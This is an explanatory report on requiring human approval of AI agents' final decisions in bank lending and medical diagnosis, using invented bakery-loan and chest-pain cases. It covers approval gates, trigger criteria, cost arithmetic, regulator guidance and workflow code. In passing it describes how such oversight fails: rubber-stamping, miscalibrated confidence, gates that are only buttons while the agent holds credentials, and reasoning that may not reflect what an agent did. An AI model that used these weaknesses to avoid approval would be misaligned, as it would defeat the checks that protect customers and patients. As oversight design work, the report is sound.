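# Human sign-off on AI agents' final decisions in finance and medical diagnosis

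## What final-decision approval is and where it comes from

Final-decision approval is a rule that the result of an AI agent's work has no effect outside the system until a named person approves it. The agent may read files, question a patient, do calculations and write a report, but someone with the authority to do so must release the loan offer, payment or diagnosis. The rule suits banks and hospitals because people there were signing off other people's work long before software could prepare it.

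An agent is an AI system that plans steps, uses tools (such as functions for searching a database or sending a message) and can act on other systems. IMDA, the Singaporean regulator, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on the definition, but the common features it lists are much the same. An agent chain is several agents or steps in sequence, each working on the output of the one before. The deployer is the bank, hospital or other organisation that uses the agent.

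### Two invented cases

A bakery applies to a bank for a five-year loan of £120,000. The bank uses a chain of three agents: one collects the accounts, bank statements and credit file, the second works out whether the business earns enough to repay, and the third drafts a credit recommendation for a loan officer. The draft recommends approving the loan, based on £46,000 a year in cash available for repayments of £29,000. That is a ratio of about 1.6, above the bank's minimum of 1.25. But £15,000 of the cash was a one-off insurance payout after a flood, and without it the ratio falls to 1.07.

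In the other invented case, a man of 58 writes to a clinic's diagnostic agent about a burning tightness in his chest. The agent takes his history by text, writes a note for the physician and drafts a message telling him that he probably has acid reflux and should take an acid-suppressing drug for four weeks, then come back if he is no better. He also told the agent that the tightness comes on when he carries shopping upstairs and passes when he sits down, but the agent left this out of the note. This is the classic pattern of angina, a sign of narrowed heart arteries.

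The clinic's agent follows the design of a real system, guardrailed AMIE, which a team largely from Google built and tested with patient actors. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how one agent talks with the patient, another checks each reply and removes individual medical advice, and a third writes the note and the draft message. A physician reviews the case later, when convenient.

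The loan officer and the physician are the approvers, the people who approve, edit, reject or send back the agent's result. The approval gate is the part of the software that holds the result until the approver's decision is on record. An approval trigger is a condition that makes an agent seek approval, such as an amount or a risk class; the bank might set one at £50,000. The evidence packet is what the approver sees: the proposal, its sources, its uncertainties and the checks already run. The decision on the bakery may depend heavily on whether the packet includes the bank statement showing the payout.

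Two rates describe how well an approver does the job. The catch rate is the share of wrong results that the approver stops or corrects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct results that the approver stops or wrongly changes. Suppose the chain produces 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and an officer stops 30 of the wrong drafts and 19 of the 950 correct ones. The officer's catch rate is 60% and false-rejection rate is 2%, and 20 wrong decisions still go out. Neither rate means much alone, because an officer could catch every error by rejecting every draft, or avoid false rejections by approving every draft.

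Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output against available evidence. Rubber-stamping is approving without a review that could have changed the result. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A physician who reads the whole conversation, notices the detail about the stairs and still defers to the agent's diagnosis of acid reflux shows automation bias after a real review. An officer who clicks through forty drafts in a morning because the queue is long is rubber-stamping, whether or not he trusts the software.

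### What approval at the end can prevent

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists three ways firms can have a person oversee an AI agent: approval before action, supervision while a workflow runs, and review by exception. Software developers can also require approval of each tool call, which is often what people mean by a "human in the loop".

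LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, documentation for a framework for building agents, shows how approval works. Code checks each tool call the model proposes against a policy. If the call matches, the framework halts execution, saves the state, and waits for a person's answer. A developer might require approval for writing to files and running database commands but not for just reading.

Such a gate can stop an agent from deleting a customer's record halfway through a job, whereas approval at the end would come too late. It would do very little for the bakery, however. The officer would see harmless requests to read the accounts, read the statements and save a spreadsheet. None of them would show the mistake about the payout, because the agent made it while interpreting the documents between those requests. The two arrangements are the same when the agent's last act is itself a tool call. A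 gate on the call that sends the offer or releases the money is final-decision approval, provided the officer sees the case and not just the call's parameters.

Approval at the end cannot undo effects the agent has already had, including through what it says to a patient. If the agent says that this sounds like reflux, the patient may stop worrying, whatever the physician signs later. Guardrailed AMIE therefore has an agent that checks every reply, to keep the patient from hearing a diagnosis before a physician has approved it.

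In monitoring with a power to intervene, a person watches the agent act and can stop it. The person can prevent more of the harm when it takes longer to happen. A monitor who spots the payout error can halt the chain before the next application, and perhaps hold the bakery's money if the transfer takes a day. But a monitor cannot recall a message that the patient has already read.

Review after the event prevents the least harm in the case being reviewed, though it may prevent a good deal in later ones. An auditor who finds insurance payouts counted as income in a dozen files can have the calculation fixed permanently. But the bakery already has a loan it can barely afford, which the bank might restructure, and the clinic may or may not reach the man with the chest pain in time.

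### The approver's four answers

The officer can approve the result, which releases it unchanged, and the bakery gets its offer. He can edit the result before releasing it, in this case by taking the payout out of the income and cutting the loan to £100,000, which brings the ratio to about 1.28. He can reject it, which ends the agent's part in the case, so nothing goes out and he assesses the bakery himself. Or he can send it back to the agent with an instruction, such as to recompute the income without one-off items, and the new draft comes to the gate again.

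Rejecting the agent's result is different from declining the customer's application. If a loan officer rejects a draft that recommends refusal, the draft has no effect, and a person must still decide whether to grant the loan.

Software does not always distinguish between rejecting a proposal and sending it back. In LangChain, a rejection skips the proposed call and returns the person's feedback to the model, which may then try something else, so it works more like sending back. The framework also has a "respond" option for questions the agent asks the person. LangChain tells developers not to use it for refusals, because the model treats the reply as a successful result. Physicians working with guardrailed AMIE could edit the note and the message, sign off, or choose a follow-up consultation. The last option amounts to a rejection, because the doctor then takes over the patient's care.

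Once the officer rewrites the income figure, he becomes its preparer, and nobody has checked the new figure. This problem is easy to miss because editing looks like the most helpful response. LangChain also advises keeping edits small, since a heavily changed call may lead the model to change its approach and run the tool more than once, which could repeat a payment. IMDA suggests matching the form of the response to the stakes, with a plain yes or no for simple actions such as database access, editing for something like a plan, and a written justification for high-risk actions.

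### Where two published scales put it

For decades, engineers have graded automation by how much of the work the human does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea vehicles through the levels of driving automation. The scale in Mills's review has five levels, each named after the person's role.

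| Level | The person's role | Example from Mills | The bakery loan (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | AI summarises product terms | The officer asks for a summary of the accounts and does the rest |
| 2 | Collaborator | AI compares savings products with the user's input | The officer and the agent split the work on the file |
| 3 | Consultant | AI builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | The agent runs the assessment and asks how to treat seasonal sales |
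| 4 | Approver | AI prepares an application or transfer for approval | The agent drafts the recommendation and the officer signs |
| 5 | Observer | AI executes approved actions and logs them for review | The agent makes offers within limits and the officer watches the figures |

Final-decision approval belongs at level 4, but only loosely. Mills writes that the person at this level "authorises key steps", which doesn't specify the steps. He took the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), where level 4 is more permissive than the word "approver" suggests. The agent contacts the user only when it cannot proceed alone because of a failure, a missing password, or an action that counts as consequential. An agent could therefore be at level 4 and still deliver most of its results without anyone's approval. IMDA's adaptation is similarly permissive, with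 approval required for, say, payments above a set amount.

The difference matters because Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions and consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work. Credit decisions and diagnosis look much more like the second kind. They also list as an open problem how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval. Requiring approval for every final result avoids that problem but requires more reviewing. A bank that describes its lending agent as "level 4" therefore hasn't specified whether a person must approve each loan.

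Mills applies the scale to retail finance, where he reports that more than half of surveyed firms are piloting or deploying agents. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) cautions that wholesale firms should not assume the findings apply to them. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, the review would also have the FCA develop its own AI tools up to the consultant and approver levels, but not the observer level.

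The medical scale ranks systems by what they are allowed to do. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test medical language models, starts at level 0, where a model explains general facts, such as what MRI is. At level 1 it extracts and organises information from records. At level 2 it gives advice about a particular patient but takes no action. At level 3 it plans, calls tools and queues draft orders, messages or referrals, which a clinician reviews, changes and signs. Level 3 in medicine is close to level 4 in finance, but its sign-off rule is stricter because execution requires a clinician's independent review.

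The clinic's agent sits at level 3 because its message to the patient is ready to send. If it only suggested "acid reflux" and left the physician to write the message, it would sit at level 2. Ye and colleagues point out that level 2 makes clinicians turn text into orders by hand, which adds work and risks transcription errors. Preparing the action for approval avoids that work, but it probably also removes a moment when the physician would have had to think the decision through again. They also report that studies of decision support have found clinicians relying too much on automated suggestions.

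### Maker-checker and the co-signed report

Maker-checker is the banking rule that the person who prepares a transaction (the maker) may not be the one who approves it (the checker). Kayhan (2024), who works on fraud risk at Citi, explains that everybody makes a mistake eventually, and a second person may notice what looks wrong or suspicious. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle*, an entry in an online handbook, gives credit approval as the classic example, with a second, independent person reviewing and signing each decision. In the bakery case, the loan officer is still that second person, and the agent has replaced the first.

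The rule guards against theft as well as error. In *Banking and Bookkeeping*, the security engineer Ross Anderson explains that split responsibility forces most fraudsters to find an accomplice, and that audit complements it. He adds that this kind of control is an illusion on many computer systems. Developers may build it only into the user interface, so someone with administrator access can alter the underlying records. An approval gate has the same flaw if it is only a button on a screen and the agent holds working credentials for the payment system.

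In medicine, the same habit is part of training. Under a University of Toledo policy (2023), first in force in 1992, trainee radiologists go through their films with a senior radiologist during working hours. On call, they often give a preliminary reading, which the senior reviews later. This shows that the older practice was never purely approval in advance. A preliminary reading presumably exists so that somebody can treat the patient before morning, and in those cases the senior checks it only after treatment has begun.

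American insurance rules also give physicians a financial reason to review what they sign. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays for the reading of a scan if a teaching physician performed the reading or reviewed it with the trainee, according to UTHealth Houston's *Teaching Physician Attestations*. The federal regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Teaching setting requirements for the interpretation of diagnostic radiology*, requires the records to document how far the teaching physician took part. When the trainee writes and signs the report, the teaching physician must state that he or she looked at both the image and the report, and either agrees with the findings or has revised them. Applied to an AI agent that talks with patients, the same standard would require the physician to read the conversation as well as the agent's note.

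Outside radiology, the model is less exact. In some settings, senior physicians co-sign the prescriptions, tests and referrals that nurse practitioners and junior doctors propose. Vedadi and colleagues extend this practice to all individual medical advice. They also found no standard protocol for such supervision, which varies by jurisdiction, so designers of approval gates have had a precedent to follow but little detailed guidance.

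### When the preparer is a machine

Under the older arrangements, the makers' pace limited how many files a checker received. IMDA describes a report-drafting system at PwC Singapore in which three agents draft sections in seconds for specialists to check and approve. As a hypothetical example, if the lending chain finishes a draft every two minutes, it produces 240 in an eight-hour day. An officer who needs fifteen minutes for a proper review can check 32. The bank then needs seven or eight officers, a slower chain, or fewer cases that wait for approval. If it keeps one officer and changes nothing, he has two minutes per loan. Mills lists overloaded reviewers first among the ways oversight weakens.

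Errors also look different when an AI agent prepares the draft. A tired clerk may leave a field blank, and a senior radiologist knows which trainees are new and need closer checking. Language models produce what Ye and colleagues call "fluent but unfaithful text", so a sentence that misreports a flood payout as regular income reads as smoothly as the correct sentences around it. How well a draft reads is therefore little help to the approver in deciding which drafts to check closely. Questioning the preparer also helps less than it does with a person because, as IMDA notes, a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. One faulty step in a chain can also put the same mistake into every file it processes, whereas a clerk's slip usually affects only one.

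Maker-checker works partly because both people have something to lose. The maker can be fired or prosecuted, and a maker who wants to steal must persuade a colleague to take the same risk. An AI agent faces neither risk, so the responsibility that two people used to share now falls on the approver and the deployer. Vedadi and colleagues state that the overseeing physician remains accountable for the clinical decision, and Mills holds that firms remain responsible for their services even when they use someone else's agent. The separation of roles can also disappear unnoticed. If a loan officer writes the agent's instructions and then approves its drafts, the same person is both maker and checker.

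## Choosing which decisions must wait for a person

The lending bank has 240 drafts a day and time to review 32, so it must either hire more officers or send some drafts out without an officer's review. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests choosing which decisions to review by customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. Deployers should also consider novelty, because they estimate an agent's error rate from cases they have already seen.

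### The criteria

An error is reversible only if someone notices it in time and can undo it. The bank can withdraw the bakery's offer until the owner signs, and can restructure the loan later, but neither helps unless someone spots the insurance payout. The clinic can call the man with chest pain, but nothing would prompt anyone to do so during the four weeks he takes the acid-suppressing drug. Being able to fix errors later is therefore a weak reason to skip approval unless the deployer also has a way to find them.

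The size of the possible harm is the easiest criterion to program, since an amount is a number, but an agent can easily get round it by accident. If an agent pays a £60,000 invoice in two instalments of £30,000, neither payment reaches a £50,000 limit, so the bank should probably apply the limit to the total paid to one recipient over some period. Small errors can also add up to a large loss. A £40 mistake in the interest on each of 20,000 accounts costs £800,000, which is a good reason to hold the batch even though nobody would hold a single account.

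The effect on the customer or patient should be a separate criterion because the deployer often doesn't bear the loss. If the bank wrongly refuses a loan to a sound bakery, it loses some interest, while the owner may lose the business. The bank is also unlikely to discover the mistake, since it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In diagnosis, the patient bears nearly all of the harm. Pan lists rejected loans, suspected fraud cases and large transfers to new recipients as decisions that may warrant human judgment.

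A decision can be uncertain because evidence is missing, documents disagree, or a result is close to a limit. If a business has a repayment ratio of 1.27 and the minimum is 1.25, a small mistake can change the decision, whereas at 1.6 only a large mistake can. The bakery's file contained a large mistake, so closeness to the limit is a useful trigger for review but can't be the only one.

A case is novel if it differs from those the deployer tested the agent on. A bank that has tested its chain on shops and restaurants doesn't know the error rate for a fishing boat with seasonal income. Even for familiar cases, old test results may no longer apply after the agent changes, for instance when the bank installs a new model or connects a new tool.

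The table gives an invented set of triggers for the two cases.

| Criterion | The lending bank holds a draft if | The clinic holds a message if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversibility | it would send money out of the bank | it contains treatment advice |
| Size of harm | total lending to the borrower would exceed £50,000 | a life-threatening cause is possible |
| Effect on the person | it recommends refusal | the patient would start, stop or delay treatment |
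| Uncertainty | the ratio is within 0.1 of the minimum, or documents disagree | more than one diagnosis fits the history |
| Novelty | the tests included no business of this type | the tests included no patients like this one |

The bakery's loan would wait because of its amount, and the message about reflux would wait for at least three reasons. Meeting any one criterion is enough to hold a case. A deployer could instead give points for each criterion and hold only cases above some total, which would reduce the number of reviews. But a routine, well-documented payment of £2 million might then score low on everything except size and go through without review.

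### When review pays for itself

The criteria identify cases that deserve attention, but not how much a deployer should pay for it. Let p be the share of results that are wrong and L the average loss when a wrong result goes out. Without review, the average cost per case is p·L. With review, the deployer pays r for the approver's time on every case. It still loses (1−c)·p·L on the errors that the approver misses, where c is the catch rate. It also loses (1−p)·f·D on correct results that the approver wrongly stops, where f is the false-rejection rate and D is the cost of each false rejection. Comparing the two totals, review is cheaper when

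p·c·L > r + (1−p)·f·D

Suppose the lending chain gets 4% of its drafts wrong and each wrong draft costs £5,000. Officers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly stop 3% of the correct drafts. Each review costs £20 and each false rejection costs £500. Review then saves 0.04 × 0.6 × £5,000 = £120 per case and costs £20 + 0.96 × 0.03 × £500 = £34.40. Over 1,000 loans, errors would cost £200,000 without review. With review, the total would be £114,400, made up of £80,000 for the 16 errors that officers miss and £34,400 for reviews and false rejections.

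If the bank improves the chain until only 0.4% of drafts are wrong, the saving from review falls to £12 per case and its cost rises slightly to £34.94, so review no longer pays on cost alone. Even an officer who caught every error and never stopped a correct draft would only break even, saving £20 per case for £20 of time. With the original officers, review breaks even when about 1.2% of drafts are wrong.

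A bank can use the same formula to set an amount trigger. At an error rate of 0.4%, review still saves more than it costs on loans where a mistake would cost more than about £14,600. L is lower when mistakes can be reversed. If the bank recovers eight in ten misdirected payments of £5,000, at a cost of £100 each, the average loss is £1,080. At a 4% error rate, review would then save about £26 per payment, which is less than it costs.

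Faster reviews cost less but probably catch fewer errors. In the 4% example, cutting the cost of a review from £20 to £5 saves the bank £15 per case but loses it £20 per case if the catch rate drops from 60% to 50% as a result. The catch rate is the hardest input to measure, because the bank has to test its officers on cases with known answers.

### What the cost rule leaves out

The rule compares average losses in money, so following it can mean skipping review where a person ought to decide. An average doesn't show who bears the errors. An overall error rate of 0.4% could mean 0.2% for most applicants and 4.2% for the one in twenty who recently immigrated and have thin credit files. Those applicants may have a right to fair treatment that doesn't depend on what their refusals cost the bank. For some decisions, the law requires a person regardless of the expected losses.

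When catastrophic errors are rare, it is hard to estimate how much review saves. If an agent makes a £20 million error once in 100,000 cases, review that catches 60% of these errors saves an average of £120 per case. If the error happens once in a million cases, review saves £12. As in the lending example, the higher saving justifies review and the lower one does not, but here the bank would need several hundred thousand cases to tell which error rate is right. An average is also the wrong measure for a loss that would close the bank or kill a patient, because good results in later cases can't make up for it.

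Some duties apply regardless of cost. A physician owes each patient a considered diagnosis, and a clinic can't discharge that duty by showing that its errors do little harm on average. Similarly, Pan argues that banks may still need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely changes anything. It is sensible to settle these cases first and then apply the cost rule to the rest.

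### Triggers based on the agent's confidence

An agent can attach a confidence to each result, and the deployer can hold results below, say, 90% for human review. This would direct reviewers to the results most likely to be wrong, but only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the results with a stated confidence of 90% are correct.

Suppose the lending chain reports 99% confidence on 800 drafts and 80% on another 200. If those figures are accurate, 8 of the 800 and 40 of the 200 are wrong. A 90% trigger sends the 200 to an officer, and each review costs £32 and saves £600 on average. Reviewing one of the other 800 would cost nearly £35 and save only £30 on average, so those drafts are better left unreviewed.

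If the agent's confidence is poorly calibrated, 40 of the same 48 errors could be among the 800 confident drafts and 8 among the 200 doubtful ones. The officer would then review drafts with an error rate of 4%, while the bank released drafts with an error rate of 5%. Each review of a released draft would have saved £150. The bank would have done slightly better by choosing drafts for review at random, and its records would still show an officer reviewing every draft that the agent flagged.

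A bank can correct for an agent's overconfidence only if the agent's confidence scores still separate good drafts from bad ones. If results marked 99% are right 95% of the time and results marked 95% are right 80% of the time, the bank can discover this by comparing the scores with outcomes, then raise the threshold for skipping human review. In lending, this comparison is slow because a bad loan may take years to default, and the bank may have replaced the model by then.

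The bakery example shows how a confident error arises. Once the second agent had counted the insurance payout as income, the file looked strong, and the third agent had no reason to report doubt about a ratio of 1.6. The last agent in a chain usually reports its confidence on the assumption that the earlier steps were right. A chain of three steps that are each right 95% of the time is right only about 86% of the time, if their errors are independent and any one error spoils the result.

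A deployer can rely less on the agent's assessment of its own work by basing triggers on facts checked outside the agent. The bank could run a separate calculation of regular income from the raw statements and hold any draft whose figure differs from the result by more than 10%. The clinic could use simple software to search the conversation for mentions of pain that comes on with exertion. Such checks only find errors that somebody thought of in advance.

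### An experiment on where to send people

In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split each case into parts, had an AI score every part, and then asked which few parts a person should also judge. Earlier methods mostly decide whether to pass a whole case to a person.

Under a linear model, the rule ranks each part by the product of two quantities: how much human judgments of that part vary in ways the AI's scores don't explain, and the squared weight of that unexplained variation in predicting the outcome. In lending, if an agent overstates every firm's cash flow by the same amount, the bank can subtract the error, so an officer adds little. An officer adds a lot if the agent gives almost every firm the same score for stability of income while officers' scores differ widely, provided stability matters for the decision.

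The rule was tested on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. Three fairly cheap language models scored the papers on ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model also extracted human scores for each aspect from existing reviews. A statistical model then combined the AI scores with the selected human scores to predict the average reviewer score on a ten-point scale.

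The models scored papers badly on their own. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini directly for a score, it missed by about 1.87 points on average, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of 2,246 papers the conference had rejected. A fitted model using only GPT-5-mini's aspect scores missed by about 0.70. Human judgments on all ten aspects reduced the error to 0.481, but GPT-5-mini's scores plus human judgments on three aspects did as well, at 0.475. With the other two models, adding human judgments on three aspects brought the error within 0.013 points of the full human review.

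With a budget of two aspects, selecting those where the AI was likely to disagree most with people did 0.08 to 0.14 points worse than the main rule. The main rule picked the same three aspects for every paper: evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A rule that adapted to the AI's output on each paper did slightly worse than this fixed selection. This is some support for using a fixed list of triggers over ones that respond to the AI's output, although Tan and colleagues also found in a simulation that adapting helps when cases fall into distinct types.

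It is unclear how far this carries over to loans or diagnoses. No reviewer worked with the system, and the researchers list medicine and credit as untested. The human judgments and the target scores also came from the same reviews, which inflates the results. When the researchers took the judgments and the scores from different reviewers, human judgments on three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement available from adding all ten to the AI scores. The researchers don't claim that the method saves hours, because a reviewer has to read the paper however few questions follow. A loan officer likewise has to read the file before answering even a few questions.

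The rule never selected ethics and societal impact, which fewer than 4% of reviews discussed. A method based on variation gives little weight to a question that rarely comes up, however serious it is when it does, and the cost rule has much the same weakness. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation decide in advance which such factors a person must always judge. Having a person always judge ethics added one question per paper and changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071 points. They also want a qualified person to make every final decision, and a record of which parts no human judged.

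### Guidance from the Financial Stability Board and Singapore

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, proposes that firms match human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each AI use. This is the tenth of twelve practices in its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft dated 10 June. The FSB's guidance isn't binding, and firms can adapt it to their size and risks.

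The draft presents human approval of every decision as one of several options, suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. Another option is for people to step in only when necessary, such as when an output has a low confidence score. For agents, the FSB suggests requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. For payments, it suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value and preventing agents from accessing payment systems directly. It also suggests triggers for changing the form of oversight as performance changes, so a bank might return to human approval of every loan decision if errors rise.

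The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. According to the broadcaster CNA, it calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that firms are to define the specific conditions themselves, based on the risks of the application. The draft already contained this idea in a weaker form. Even so, one bank could set its trigger at £5,000 and another at £500,000, and both could claim to follow the guidance.

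The final text drops a suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

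Banks commonly give staff more authority as they gain experience. A loan officer who handles small loans well for two years might get a higher limit, on the assumption that good judgment carries over to somewhat larger ones. That assumption is much weaker for an agent, which might handle hundreds of ordinary files correctly and then misread an insurance payout that a trainee would have questioned. An update may also change how an agent with a good record behaves. A bank can still relax an approval trigger based on past results, but only for the version of the agent and the kind of case that produced them.

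The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, has a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime ("runtime" means while the agent is operating). Pan describes it in The Business Times as more detailed guidance on how firms can authorise agents' actions, record them and escalate them for human review. It complements the authority's broader AI guidelines, under which a firm's controls should be proportionate to its risk exposure and the scale and nature of its AI use. Adjusting limits during operation may still be some way off. When Pan raised the idea with an executive of a global bank, the executive said it was a hard question that needed more study.

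### The case against broad approval

Firms object mainly to the cost. According to Pan, the consultancy McKinsey found that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, made up 20% to 25%. If oversight costs are proportional to the number of cases reviewed, halving that number would cut variable costs by more than a third.

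That figure comes second-hand from a technology vendor's executive, and it describes a customer-service agent, where most mistakes are presumably cheaper than a bad loan. It also covers only the spending side of the cost rule. Whether oversight takes up three quarters of running costs or a tenth, its value depends on the losses it prevents. The figure does show that human time can cost more than the AI, so cheaper models alone won't make broad approval affordable.

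The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) represents large financial firms that would have to pay for the reviewers. In its response to the June draft, it asked the FSB to avoid language that could require human oversight for every use. It argued that for lower-risk and internal productivity uses, automated controls, alerts, comparison with other models and independent testing may work as well as manual steps that add no value, and may be easier to sustain. The argument is sound for these uses, since the cost rule leads to the same conclusion when errors are rare and do little harm. But GFMA accepts that oversight should be proportionate to materiality, so this is not an argument against having a person approve loans or diagnoses.

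The best reply to the cost objection is that a deployer can narrow the triggers for approval instead of abandoning it. In the lending example with an error rate of 0.4%, 1,000 drafts contain four errors. Suppose three of them are among the 100 drafts in which the separate income check found a one-off receipt. With the same costs and catch rate as before, the average results are as follows.

| Drafts that wait | Errors stopped | Losses avoided | Cost of review and false rejections | Net result |
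| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 2.4 | £12,000 | £34,940 | −£22,940 |
| The 100 with a one-off receipt | 1.8 | £9,000 | £3,455 | +£5,545 |

The narrow trigger keeps three quarters of the benefit for about a tenth of the cost. It also cuts reviews from 1,000 to 100, which the single officer, who can do 32 a day, could finish in just over three days.

It is hard to know in advance where the errors are. The bank in the example knows that one-off receipts are a problem because somebody has already found errors in them, and the 900 drafts it no longer reviews could contain errors of another kind. Tan and colleagues recommend full human review of a random fraction of cases for a similar reason, since AI errors tend to repeat across cases and can go unnoticed where people have stopped looking. Reviewing a random 5% of the 900 would cost the bank about £1,600. The cost rule alone wouldn't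 justify this review, but without it the bank would have little basis for believing that its error rate is still 0.4%.

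## Building the pause into the agent's workflow

Once a trigger has put the bakery's loan on hold, the draft may sit in the officer's queue for a minute or a long weekend. The software has to keep the case intact until the officer decides, then release exactly what the officer approved or nothing. Most of the engineering deals with what can change in the meantime. The server may restart, the agent may produce a new draft, the officer may go on leave, or the bakery may borrow from someone else.

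### One loan through the gate

The last agent in the chain first turns its recommendation into a structured proposal, with separate fields for the action (sending an offer), the borrower, the amount, the term and the letter. A program can compare an amount field with a limit or an earlier version, which it can't do reliably with a paragraph of text.

The workflow then stores the proposal and the evidence packet and saves its place in the job before notifying the officer. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, security guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends this order. The officer should normally read the material in the same password-protected application where he answers, because there is too much of it for an email.

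The gate records his answer. A separate component checks that the approval still applies and then sends the offer, using a credential (such as a password or access token) that the agents don't have. In pseudocode:

```
PREPARE
    proposal = result of the agent chain, as named fields
    packet   = proposal + evidence + checks already run
    store packet
    mark     = fingerprint(packet, policy version)
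    save the state of the job, mark, and a deadline in 3 days
    notify the approver with a link
    stop running

ON AN ANSWER, OR AT THE DEADLINE
    record answer, approver, time and reason against mark
    no answer  -> close the request, release nothing, alert a second approver
    reject     -> close the request, give the case to a person
    send back  -> the agent redrafts; go to PREPARE
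    edit       -> save the edited proposal; go to PREPARE with another approver
    approve    -> go to RELEASE

RELEASE   (a separate component, the only one with the credential)
    stop unless the approval is unexpired and unused
    stop unless the approver still has authority for this amount
    stop unless a new fingerprint equals mark
    stop unless the outside facts are materially the same
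    send, with the request number as idempotency key
    record the outcome
```

### Waiting for days

An ordinary program waits by staying in memory, so a server restart on Saturday would lose the bakery's case. A durable wait avoids this by saving the job's state to a database and stopping the program. When the officer answers on Monday, the program resumes from the saved state. LangChain builds this into LangGraph, its library for agents that run as a graph of steps, and tells developers to use persistent storage such as a database in production.

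Quarkus' *Human-in-the-Loop Pattern*, a tutorial for Java developers, shows the problem with keeping a paused workflow in memory. In its example, a manager at a car rental firm must approve the disposal of any damaged car worth more than $15,000. The workflow waits up to five minutes and treats no response as a rejection, but it leaves the request open in the database. If the manager approves it later, the database records an approval for a case that the workflow has already handled as rejected. After a restart, the manager could also approve a request that no workflow is waiting for. A bank that copied this teaching code would have records that don't match its actions.

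During a long wait, the bank is also likely to update the agent. In its *Human-in-the-loop* guide to the JavaScript version of the Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each paused run and keeping the old version of the toolkit installed beside the new one. The run can then resume on compatible code.

### Steps that may run twice

Resuming from saved state often means repeating work. In LangGraph, the step that asked for approval restarts from its first line when the answer arrives, so anything it did before the pause happens twice. Suppose the step also adds £120,000 to the bank's total of reserved lending before it pauses. After the officer answers, the total would be £120,000 too high. Setting the reservation for this case to £120,000 would instead be idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing. LangChain advises developers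 to make any effects before the pause idempotent or move them after it.

A less obvious problem is that resuming a step can repeat the model's work. If one step both drafts the letter and asks for approval, the resumed step drafts the letter again, and a language model may produce different wording or even a different amount. The new letter may then differ from the one the officer approved. Drafting therefore belongs in an earlier step, whose result the workflow saves before asking for approval. In *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes its own solution for agents that write and run code. After approval, the same code runs again from the start, but calls that had already finished return their logged results.

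The offer could also go out twice if the connection fails during sending and the release component retries without confirmation that the first message arrived. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a reference number that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeat. This works only if the receiving system supports such keys, so a bank should check that every payment system does before it allows automatic retries.

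### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely, and Cloudflare's workflows can wait for months or years, but an approval request should expire much sooner. The bakery's bank statements go out of date, and an officer working through old requests may not notice. In lending, the safest default is to release nothing if no one responds. AWS recommends escalating to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back to a safe outcome, usually blocking the operation. Cloudflare's examples for expense claims include a reminder after 4 hours, escalation after 24 hours and a time limit of 7 days.

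If nobody answers, the bakery shouldn't get a refusal letter either, because no one has considered its application. In the Quarkus tutorial, the supervising agent's instructions are to treat a rejection as a decision to do the opposite of what the agent proposed. If the agent proposes keeping a valuable car and nobody answers within five minutes, the time-out counts as a rejection, so the instructions call for disposing of the car.

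Delay is also dangerous in the clinic. Holding back the message about reflux prevents false reassurance, but it leaves a man who may have angina waiting. The deadline for review should be short, perhaps an hour, after which the case should pass to another physician. The patient also needs to be told from the start that no physician has reviewed his case yet, and which symptoms mean he should call for emergency help.

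An approval needs an expiry time, because release may come some time after the officer's answer. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes short-lived approvals that each cover one exact action, once. In its example, a team finishes a report before the release time, and an approval service reviews the exact request in advance. At release, the gate checks that the request still matches and that the approval is valid and unused. In the developers' own trial on Microsoft Azure, 4,800 file writes completed and the stored content matched the approved content. The trial shows that the mechanism works in normal use, but doesn't measure how often it would stop a bad request.

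### Approving the exact content

The officer's approval should cover one proposal, not the case in general. The software in the Quarkus tutorial files each pending request under the car's number. If the agent makes a new proposal for the same car while a request is still open, the software attaches the new proposal to the old request. A manager could then read a proposal to keep the car, approve it, and unknowingly release a later proposal to scrap it.

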